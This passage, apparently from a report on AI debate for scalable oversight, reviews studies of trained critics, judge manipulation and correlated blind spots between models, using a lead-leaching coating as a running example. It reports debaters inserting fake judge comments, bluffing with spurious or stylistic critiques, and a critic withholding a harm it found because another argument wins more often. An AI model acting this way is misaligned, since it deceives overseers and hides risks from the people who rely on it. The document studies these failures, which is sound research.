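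A second construction shows that regret isn't always enough. It has unlimited ordinary questions and one special question, for which the judge announces the correct answer whatever the debaters say. On the ordinary questions, the proposer knows the correct answer but not which argument will persuade the judge, so it can be made to lose half the time. Lechner and colleagues consider a proposer that also guesses at random every time the special question comes up, even after the judge has announced the answer. This proposer still loses no more than half the time in the worst case, so it counts as optimal. But if the special question comes up in all T rounds, it makes about T/2 mistakes, while two cooperating debaters make at most one because they remember the judge's answer.

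This gap depends heavily on the choice of strategy. A proposer that remembered the answer to the special question would have the same worst-case regret and would learn immediately. The construction shows that opposed debaters can fail to learn while meeting a reasonable-sounding standard, but not that opposition forces them to fail. Both constructions are existence results and don't establish what happens in typical debates.

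Developers also cannot simply switch to cooperation. Lechner and colleagues assume that cooperating debaters both want to find the truth, but debate is meant for systems whose aims nobody can take for granted.

The results on judging errors may matter more for delayed harms. Suppose there are 400 possible arguments that a coating is harmful, and exactly one of them persuades the judge if the coating is harmful, while none does if it is safe. Two cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round, so they finish in 200 rounds. If they alternate between answering "safe" and "harmful" while they search, they make 100 mistakes and none afterwards.

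Now suppose that up to five verdicts may be wrong. A failed argument might have been the right one, so the debaters may have to try each argument six times before they can rule it out. Lechner and colleagues prove that any strategy can be forced to make on the order of the original number of mistakes times the number of wrong verdicts, here about 500. A strategy based on majority votes keeps the expected number of mistakes within a constant multiple of that product. In standard models of learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from a few errors, the number of errors is roughly added to the original number of mistakes instead of multiplying it.

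The debaters in this example try every argument systematically, which real training doesn't do. If Bob raises the lead once in 100,000 debates and the manager wrongly dismisses it, he becomes less likely to raise it again, and he may not get five more tries.

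## What trained critics have found in experiments

Researchers have trained AI critics on summaries, computer code and mathematics problems. People or programs could check most of the flaws in these experiments immediately, so no critic had to predict a delayed harm, such as a coating that fails in its eighth year. The results still give some idea of what critics learn to look for and what they do when a real flaw is hard to find.

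### Critics that learned from people

The earliest of these critics had no opponent to beat. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to imitate criticisms people had written of short summaries. In one example, an answer about a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that the kingdom was inside the video game Minecraft, and the criticism pointed this out. So this kind of criticism can identify omissions, at least when the missing fact is in a text the critic has just read.

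People who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The gain was about as large for flaws that other people had planted to mislead the reader. The models had learned from criticisms of model-written summaries, so the planted flaws were somewhat unfamiliar to them, but these flaws were still errors about a short text.

Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to tell that an answer was flawed with their ability to name a flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two closed as models got larger, and concluded that large models have relevant knowledge "they don't articulate as critiques". A model with this weakness might mark the proposal for Coating A as flawed but criticize its price instead of the actual flaw.

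Training a model by imitation doesn't directly push it to close that gap, but rewarding it for naming the flaw might. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a critic of computer code called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that scored highly with a model trained to predict those ratings.

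CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. However, the natural bugs came from code that somebody had already marked down for a clear fault, so the test could not include bugs that nobody had noticed.

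One of CriticGPT's findings resembles a delayed harm. ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files from only one directory. The function checked whether a file's path began with that directory's name, and CriticGPT warned that an attacker could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name. The function would work normally until somebody attacked it, perhaps years later. But this is a well-known programming mistake, whereas nobody has published a warning about the binder and the pigment together.

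CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, and most of these examples weren't code. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a critic can find flaws unlike those it was trained on. But nobody knows how many errors the data contained, so the count doesn't give a mention probability.

The contractors' difficulties may matter more for delayed harms than the critic's successes. Contractors agreed with one another less when they rated critiques of unaltered code than when they had planted a bug themselves and knew what a good critique should mention. Critics trained on those ratings of unaltered code also performed worse. A manager who rates warnings about an ageing binder also has no planted bug to compare them with.

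### A critic trained to win

Unlike the previous two groups, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded their critic for defeating an opponent. In their mathematics experiments, one model plays both Alice and Bob before a weaker, fixed judge. They compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone, and measured how many problems kept out of training Alice answered correctly.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
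|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Alice scored 4.7 points higher with true answers than with the judge alone, and 2.1 points higher with debate, which is about 45% of the possible gain. The comparison pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic, but includes only one run with true answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

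The more important difference came after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to fool the judge. She inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. A judge who approves all 70, along with 15 of the 30 wrong ones, scores 0.64. If Alice's tricks lead the judge to approve 27 of the wrong ones, the score drops to 0.27. Without a critic, the correlation declined steadily, but with Bob it stayed stable for much longer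 and Alice's accuracy remained near its peak. That stability is useful because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

Bob's criticisms were of mixed quality. Late in training, he often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, which convinced the judge. He also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but swaying even one vote earns Bob 0.125, while admitting that Alice is right earns him nothing.

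The researchers randomly split one set of problems into halves for training and testing, so Bob trained on the same kinds of mistakes that appeared in the test. The result is good evidence that competition keeps a critic useful on familiar kinds of flaws, but it gives no evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Winning by length and style

Before Bob had a word limit, he won almost every debate because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues enforced the limit by reducing his reward in proportion to how far he exceeded it. The penalty stopped him from dominating, and Alice's peak accuracy was similar whether he had 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words, Bob argued more aggressively, using bold type and emphatic language, and he sometimes came out ahead again.

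Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a word limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. In the coating debate, Bob can state the harm in 22 words: "After about eight years, the binder in Coating A breaks down. The pigment contains lead, which will then enter the drinking water." But the manager will want to know why a five-year test missed it, how much lead there is, and which studies support the prediction.

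Suppose Bob wins 40% of debates with a familiar complaint about cost. His warning about lead wins 25% of the time when he has 150 words for it, and 80% when he has 400. With a limit of 150 words, he will learn in training to complain about cost even if he knows about the lead. A limit meant to stop padding can therefore do the most damage when a harm needs a long explanation, as harms that take several steps to produce often do.

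Letting Alice reply is another way to restrain Bob. Kenton and colleagues added a round in which Alice answered Bob's critique. With the weakened judge, which Bob had easily fooled with invented quotations, her accuracy then nearly matched what debate had achieved with the normal judge. Her replies included text in capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the normal judge, the extra round made no difference.

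Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue about four detective stories with known solutions, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, to use more jargon, to contain logical fallacies or to fix an early impression in the reader's mind. They applied each change sometimes to the correct side and sometimes to the wrong side. Each of 369 people read one debate and named a culprit.

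The changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Speaking order had a larger effect. People chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Only 30% of participants could identify the side with the manipulated speeches. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. So a judge who recognises a trick may be able to discount it, although people who suspected the losing argument for other reasons might show the same pattern.

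The average of 8.6 points may be too high for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also told the debaters to use these techniques, so the study doesn't show that training would produce them, though Bob's long critiques and bold type suggest that it could.

Style also has an advantage over searching for harms because it works in every debate. Suppose one plan in ten has a hidden harm, and naming the harm raises Bob's chance of winning from 40% to 100%. Finding every such harm would raise his overall win rate by six percentage points. A style that added 8.6 points in every debate would help him more, and he wouldn't have to read papers about binders.

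A smaller experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, what Alice learned from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, while what she learned from the judge's verdicts carried over only slightly less well. They suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. Knowledge of how coatings age is probably even more specific.

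### Knowing the truth and persuading the judge

Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Newer versions of Bob beat the same Alice more often during roughly the first quarter of training, but showed no consistent gain after that. Alice stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. Neither debater showed signs of repeatedly losing skills and relearning them.

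A critic who has stopped improving may have found everything within its ability, or may be missing something that its reward doesn't train it to find. To learn which was true of Bob, the researchers kept Alice fixed and trained only him, this time using the true answers. In one version, they rewarded him for correctly classifying her solutions as right or wrong. He learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so he could recognise more than his reward in ordinary debates suggested.

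In the other version, the researchers rewarded Bob when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to defend Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong. His reward rose slowly. The researchers didn't investigate why, but they suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too resistant to changing its first assessment. The result resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between recognising a flaw and stating it, although here the judge may be part of the cause.

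This is bad news for the lead. Suppose the developers already knew which coatings would fail and rewarded Bob whenever the manager rejected one of those or accepted a safe one. Bob might learn to recognise a bad coating long before he learned to convince the manager.

The judge's behaviour can make a large difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used critics with no debate training and let each one agree or disagree with a proposed answer. The researchers tried five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. They scored the judge on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and compared debate with a single adviser that defended its own answer.

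| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, possibly chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | None |

The range for the first pair comes from two ways of instructing the judge. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges usually checked an answer themselves before giving a correct verdict. The smaller gpt-oss model checked answers itself in 67% to 82% of the cases the researchers reviewed when it heard from one adviser, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic took part. With a critic, it summarised the disagreement instead of working out who was right, so a critic that has found a real flaw gains little from such a judge.

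Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. When these untrained critics made mistakes, they usually approved wrong answers and seldom invented objections. Kenton and colleagues' trained Bob had the opposite fault. Training may therefore replace missed flaws with false alarms, which would help only if the judge can tell false alarms from real flaws.

### Whether it helps to train the critic

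Developers could avoid the bluffing altogether if an untrained critic did just as well, but the evidence on whether it does is divided. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) by imitating training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge read each pair of solution and critique and gave a probability that the solution was correct.

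Suppose a judge gives one solution a score of 0.9, 0.8 or 0.3, depending on which of three critiques it sees. A critic that picks a critique at random produces an average score of about 0.67, while an optimised critic picks the one that produces 0.3. An optimised proposer then chooses the solution with the highest score after criticism. The researchers could strengthen either player separately by letting it choose from more samples, and they checked the chosen solutions against the true answers.

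Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 questions, covering programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming questions, choosing solutions to please the judge lowered accuracy without a critic, and adding a critic removed this effect. But the proposer was hardly more accurate with a critic that chose the most damaging of ten critiques than with one that didn't choose. Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have settled the matter, because its estimates became noisier as the critic chose from more samples, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter.

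Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that Bob must train alongside Alice, because in their preliminary experiments she did no better with a fixed critic than with none. They give few details, so the comparison is uncertain. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a trained Alice has thousands of debates in which to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas Arcadia Alignment's proposer only chose among existing solutions. If so, a fixed critic might be enough when the proposer is lightly optimized against it but fail when the optimization is heavy.

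At about the same time, another group trained debaters on mathematics problems that its model could mostly solve before training. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and the exploitation grew worse. They suspect that the group handicapped its model by cutting short its reasoning because the problems were so easy. It seems that a dishonest critic can still leave the proposer better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues also found this when they told their critic, Bob, to mislead the weakened judge. Training never corrected Bob's bluffs, yet the accuracy of the proposer, Alice, improved about as much as with an ordinary Bob.

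That may be enough for mathematics, where solving the problem correctly is often Alice's best defence against any critic. It is less reassuring for a harm like the lead. Critics raise invented objections against safe coatings as often as against dangerous ones, so these objections give Alice no particular reason to find out how her binder ages.

Training looks more clearly useful when the debaters can quote evidence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to argue about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. The models learned to prefer speeches that were more likely to win, and as they became more skilled, the judge became more accurate. The researchers also trained a better judge because an earlier AI judge had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, according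 to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In both the training and the test, though, everything relevant was in the story.

A result for prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities instead of pointing to a flaw, is less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long texts with checkable answers. They matched the rewards closely to the theory, but found that the incentives didn't work as intended when the players were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

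The experiments don't show whether training helps a critic discover a rare objection. Selecting from 50 critiques can find one only if it is already among them. Full training could make rare arguments more common, but the experiments measured accuracy on whole sets of problems and didn't track any particular kind of objection.

### A test that leaves out one kind of flaw

The experiments differ in how closely the flaws in the test resembled those in training.

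| Study | How the critic learned | Flaws in the test | Familiar from training? | Was the truth known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Imitating people | Natural and planted flaws in summaries | Mostly | People could check the text |
| McAleese and colleagues | Human ratings | Inserted and natural bugs, some errors outside code | Mostly, except outside code | Fully only for inserted bugs |
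| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Winning debates | Wrong answers about stories | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Winning debates | Alice's errors in mathematics | Yes | Yes |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No debate training | Wrong programs and puzzle solutions | Does not apply | Yes |
| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among samples | Wrong programs, proofs and puzzle solutions | Does not apply | Yes |

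Even a "yes" in the last column takes work to establish. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the experiments on code and logic, reports that machine-generated labels marking answers as right or wrong were often mistaken, so the researchers abandoned three collections of problems.

The selection of questions can also rule out the case that matters most here, in which neither debater starts out aware of the harm. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a procedure in which two untrained models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. Weaker judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after this procedure and 49.2% after debate. But the experiment included only questions on which the two models disagreed and at least one was right. Both debaters may start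 out unaware of the lead in Coating A, and this selection would then have excluded it.

None of these studies excluded one kind of flaw from a critic's debate training and then measured how often the critic found that kind of flaw. Such a test could use invented proposals to a water utility.

1. The researchers write several thousand proposals, each with a set of background documents, and plant one serious harm in half of them. The harms are of ten kinds, such as fumes during installation, damage to pumps, and slow release of a toxic ingredient.
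2. The documents contain the facts needed to predict each harm, spread over at least two documents. Nothing that Alice is given to propose is false, so Bob can't succeed just by checking her statements.
3. Debaters train on nine kinds of harm. Slow release never appears in the training debates, the instructions or the judge's examples.
4. The researchers then test Bob on proposals with a slow release, mixed with copies from which they have removed the harm. Afterwards they start again with a different kind left out.

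Because the researchers planted the harms, they know the truth without waiting eight years. They can also check whether Bob's critique mentions the harm, much as McAleese and colleagues' contractors scored whether a critique included a particular bug. This lets them measure the mention probability m directly, regardless of how the judge votes. They use the harmless copies to measure the false-alarm probability f. Without those copies, a Bob who alleged slow release in every debate would get a perfect score.

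Bob's score is hard to interpret without comparisons. Suppose the same model finds 30% of the slow releases before any debate training, and 80% if its training includes slow release. If a Bob trained on the other nine kinds finds 75%, he has learned to search in general by competing. If he finds 35%, he has mostly learned the kinds he practised. If he finds 15%, training has narrowed what he looks for, as happened to some models in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. Training another critic on the same nine kinds, but rewarding it for human ratings, would show whether any improvement comes from competition or just from practice at criticising.

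The number of harmful proposals also matters. With 200 per critic, chance typically moves the difference between two critics by about five percentage points, so a rise from 30% to 45% would be convincing. With 28, that figure is about 13 points, so chance alone could easily produce the same rise.

Researchers could also read Bob's private reasoning. If he works out that the coating will release lead but complains about the price instead, he found the harm and left it out because the other argument was more likely to win, perhaps because of the word limit. Repeating the test with limits of 50, 150 and 500 words would show how much the limit affects whether he mentions the lead. If the lead never appears in his reasoning, he probably didn't find it, although written reasoning may leave out some of what a model knows.

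The model will still have read about slow release before its debate training, but that doesn't invalidate the test, which aims to learn whether a debater uses knowledge that nobody has rewarded it for using. Invented materials would at least prevent it from recalling a famous case. The documents make Bob's task easier than a real search, so the researchers should also vary how many he receives. A critic that finds the harm among ten documents may well miss it among a thousand, and the utility's manager needs to know how quickly m falls as the number of documents increases.

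## Blind spots that both debaters share

A second debater protects the utility only if it finds harms that the first one misses, and two copies of the same network may miss the same harms.

### What correlation does to a second search

Suppose each debater misses a harm 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In general, the chance that both miss it is

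q² + ρq(1 − q)

where q is each debater's chance of missing the harm and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the debaters always miss the same harms. With q = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, both miss the harm 21.6% of the time.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss the harm | Bob finds a harm that Alice missed | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
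| 0 | 9% | 70% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 49% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 3.2% |

A correlation of 0.6 between the debaters' misses cuts Bob's chance of finding a harm that Alice missed from 70% to 28%. The figures in the last column depend on three assumptions: 10% of coatings have a decisive harm, debaters state every harm they find, and they raise no false alarms.

Correlation matters even more when misses are rare. If each debater misses only 1% of harms, independent debaters would both miss one in 10,000. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, they would both miss about one in 166, or 60 times as many.

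Two debaters can have correlated misses without sharing any training, because some harms are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all harms are easy and each debater misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each debater misses 55%. Each debater then misses 30% of all harms. Even if the misses are independent within each half, about 15% of all harms are missed by both debaters, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. Replacing Bob with an unrelated model would not remove this part of the correlation.

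### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts as correct. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed. Comparing outputs works only if the versions rarely make the same mistake, because the outputs of versions that are wrong in the same way will match.

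Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

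Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. Independent failures would have coincided about twice, but these coincided 325 times. The correlation between them was only 0.22, so even a modest correlation can remove most of the benefit of a second version when failures are rare.

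One of the shared mistakes was an omission. The program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can do by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases, without copying from another programmer or being misled by the specification. They had failed to think of a possibility, as both debaters do with the lead.

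About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more versions. One explanation they consider is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. Another is that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. Debate training might well have the same effect as testing. If Alice often forgets something that Bob remembers, she loses debates and learns to remember it, but nothing in the game corrects what both forget. As training goes on, each debater could therefore miss fewer harms, while a larger share of the harms it still misses are ones the other misses too.

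The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced programmer's version also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence suggests, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

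### What a second model adds to the first

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) gives a formula for how much debate can gain from two models that know different things. It represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in space, and the standard for a good answer as an arrow of length 1. A model working alone scores the length of the part of the arrow that lies along its directions.

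Suppose a good verdict on Coating A depends equally on knowledge of binders and knowledge of pigments. Alice's model knows about binders and Bob's knows about pigments, so each captures about 0.71 of the arrow alone, and together they capture all of it. The lengths don't simply add up, because what Bob's model adds is at right angles to what Alice's already has. They combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the gain from debate is

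√(K² + η²) − K

where K is what the better model captures alone and η (the Greek letter eta) is what the other model adds. If K is 0.7 and η is 0.1, the gain is about 0.007. If η is also 0.7, the gain is about 0.29. Seven times as much private knowledge therefore produces about 40 times the gain, and small differences between debaters are worth very little.

If both models have identical knowledge, η is zero and debate offers no gain over one model that criticises its own answers against a set of written principles. Young argues that using one network for both debaters therefore eliminates the advantage of debate.

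Estornell and Liu reached a related conclusion in 2024 about discussions in which several language models exchange and revise answers. They found that similar models tend to settle on the majority's opinion, so a misconception learned from shared training data is likely to survive the discussion. However, those models were not rewarded for defeating one another, so they had no special incentive to attack the misconception.

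Debate can also miss a harm when each debater knows only part of what is needed to show it. Suppose only Bob knows that the pigment contains lead, and only Alice knows that the binder breaks down after eight years. If Bob mentions the lead, Alice will reply that the binder seals it in. She has no reason to add that the seal is temporary, and Bob doesn't know enough to challenge her.

Young models this difficulty as a game in which each debater either contributes its private knowledge or argues for its own position. Suppose the answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.7 if neither does, and 0.4 if only one does. Each debater receives the answer's score, plus a bonus λ if it argued for its own position. One of the debaters, Alice, moves first.

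- If λ is 0.2, Alice gets 1 when both contribute and 0.9 when neither does, so she contributes and Bob follows.
- If λ is 0.4, Bob would still contribute if Alice did, because 1 is more than 0.4 + 0.4. But Alice can get 1.1 by arguing for her own position, since Bob will then do the same. The answer scores only 0.7.

The threshold, here 0.3, is the difference between the score when both debaters contribute and the score when neither does. Above it, competition prevents them from combining their knowledge.

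This result is suggestive, but it doesn't apply directly to ordinary debate. Young's debaters both gain when the answer improves, which can't happen in a zero-sum debate. Alice would have even less reason there to volunteer how long the binder lasts. But if Bob learned about the binder from another source, he would have a strong reason to use it against her.

The formula for the gain also depends on strong assumptions. The standard for a good answer must be linear, so it can't include a rule such as "reject any coating that releases lead, whatever its other merits". Both models' knowledge must fit into one common space, the judge must apply the standard perfectly, and the debaters must reach an equilibrium. Young therefore describes the formula as an upper limit on the value of debate.

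### One network in two roles

Self-play in Go suggests that a debater can gain from an opponent with identical knowledge. The same network chooses moves for both Black and White. It may pick a move for Black that looks strong, then find the refutation when it considers the new position as White.

This is because Young compares debate with a single model that already makes full use of everything it knows. A Go player with unlimited time would have foreseen White's reply before moving. Real networks search only a little, and asking them to attack a position can make them search elsewhere.

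Suppose the debaters' network has learned the contents of both the binder paper and the pigment paper. Its reasoning covers ageing in 2% of attempts when it defends Coating A and in 30% when it attacks the coating. Two independent attempts would both miss the lead 96% of the time if both were in the defender's role, and 69% of the time if one were in each role. The second role helps considerably, although it adds nothing to what the network has learned.

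A debater may miss a harm because the network never learned a relevant fact, such as what the pigment contains, or because it hasn't connected facts it did learn, such as those about the pigment and the binder. A change of role can't supply a missing fact, but a different role, a longer search or better training might be enough to connect the facts it has. Developers could find out which problem they have by asking the network directly how long the binder lasts and what the pigment contains. If it answers both questions correctly but never raises the lead in a debate, the search is failing to use what the network learned.

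Some evidence suggests that models fail to use what they know when they check their own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a finding by Tsui that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, but caught the same errors when these came from outside. This is encouraging for self-play, because Bob receives Alice's argument as someone else's work. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained also shared one network, and debate still improved Alice's accuracy.

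Starting a new conversation doesn't always help, however. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The same model then reviewed them, either in the conversation that had produced them or in a new one. On a scale that combines how many errors a review finds with how many of its objections are correct, the reviews scored 27.1% in the old conversation and 28.6% in the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The two kinds of review also found largely the same errors. But Song didn't reward the reviewer for winning or tell it to argue a side, so a trained Bob's search might differ more from his opponent's.

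### How often different models make the same mistakes

If copies of one network share too many blind spots, developers could have models from different companies debate each other. This would help more if those models made different mistakes, but researchers have mostly found that they make similar ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

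Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but only by about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. A developer who picks a seemingly unrelated opponent for Alice may therefore get a model that is nearly the same.

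Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a more careful measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. If they actually coincide on 91%, they are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model preferred and how strongly. They applied it to 130 models, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

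These studies used multiple-choice tests, where two models can pick the same tempting wrong answer without sharing a deeper blind spot. Missing a harm is different because the debater isn't given a list that includes it. Goel and colleagues mention debate as a setting where similarity between models still needs study.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of a standard set of comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a set of comparisons about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

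Frontier models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models, at only 0.07. If these figures carry over to debate, a weaker second debater could leave fewer harms undetected than a stronger one. Suppose Alice is a frontier model that misses 8% of harms. If Bob is also a frontier model, about 4.8% of harms would escape both. If Bob is an open-weight model that misses 34% of harms, only about 3.6% would escape both, because his misses overlap less with Alice's.

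However, the figures probably make the weaker model look better than it is. A judge that can't tell which of two responses is better still picks the right one half the time, and these lucky guesses lower the correlation. A debater is not going to name a harm such as a release of lead by luck. A weak Bob might also state the harm badly or lose to Alice's reply.

Predicting a delayed harm is more like forecasting than like taking a multiple-choice test, and models' errors are even more strongly correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, but the gap between models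 and people suggests that the models also share a way of getting things wrong.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. Errors correlated at 0.59 between two different small models, compared with 0.91 between two attempts by the same model. Using a different model therefore helps, but at a correlation of 0.59, the average of 30 different models is equivalent to no more than 1.65 independent estimates.

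The common cause may be the training text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four companies' models about 300 writing systems and found that they deviated from the expected answers in nearly the same directions. The companies train their models differently, but all use text from the same web. If almost everything online describes Coating A as safe, every company's models may have learned to treat it as safe.

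Models' errors don't always overlap heavily. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. Some models were too strict and others too lenient. An overlap of 16% doesn't show that the errors are independent, though. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, only about 5% of the errors that either makes will be shared.

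### What a different model finds

Song also tested whether a different model finds errors that the first one misses, which is closer to what debate needs. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 planted errors in one round of reviews, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

The two models missed 65 of the same errors. Independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have shared about 54 misses. The correlation between the models' misses is about 0.31, well below the figures for forecasting, but the error counts are small and a computer matched the findings to the errors without a human check.

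The improvement may also come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the pieces that allowed the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, while one review by each model found 82. That difference could be chance. Cheaper models from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. So the experiment supports adding a strong second model, but doesn't show that the gain came from the models being different.

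How often the models noticed an error also depended on its kind. Claude noticed 19% of omissions from programs or documents and GPT-5.4 noticed 21%, but they found about half of the factual errors. Harms that a proposal never mentions resemble omissions, and two models can both be poor at noticing omissions even if they differ in what else they notice.

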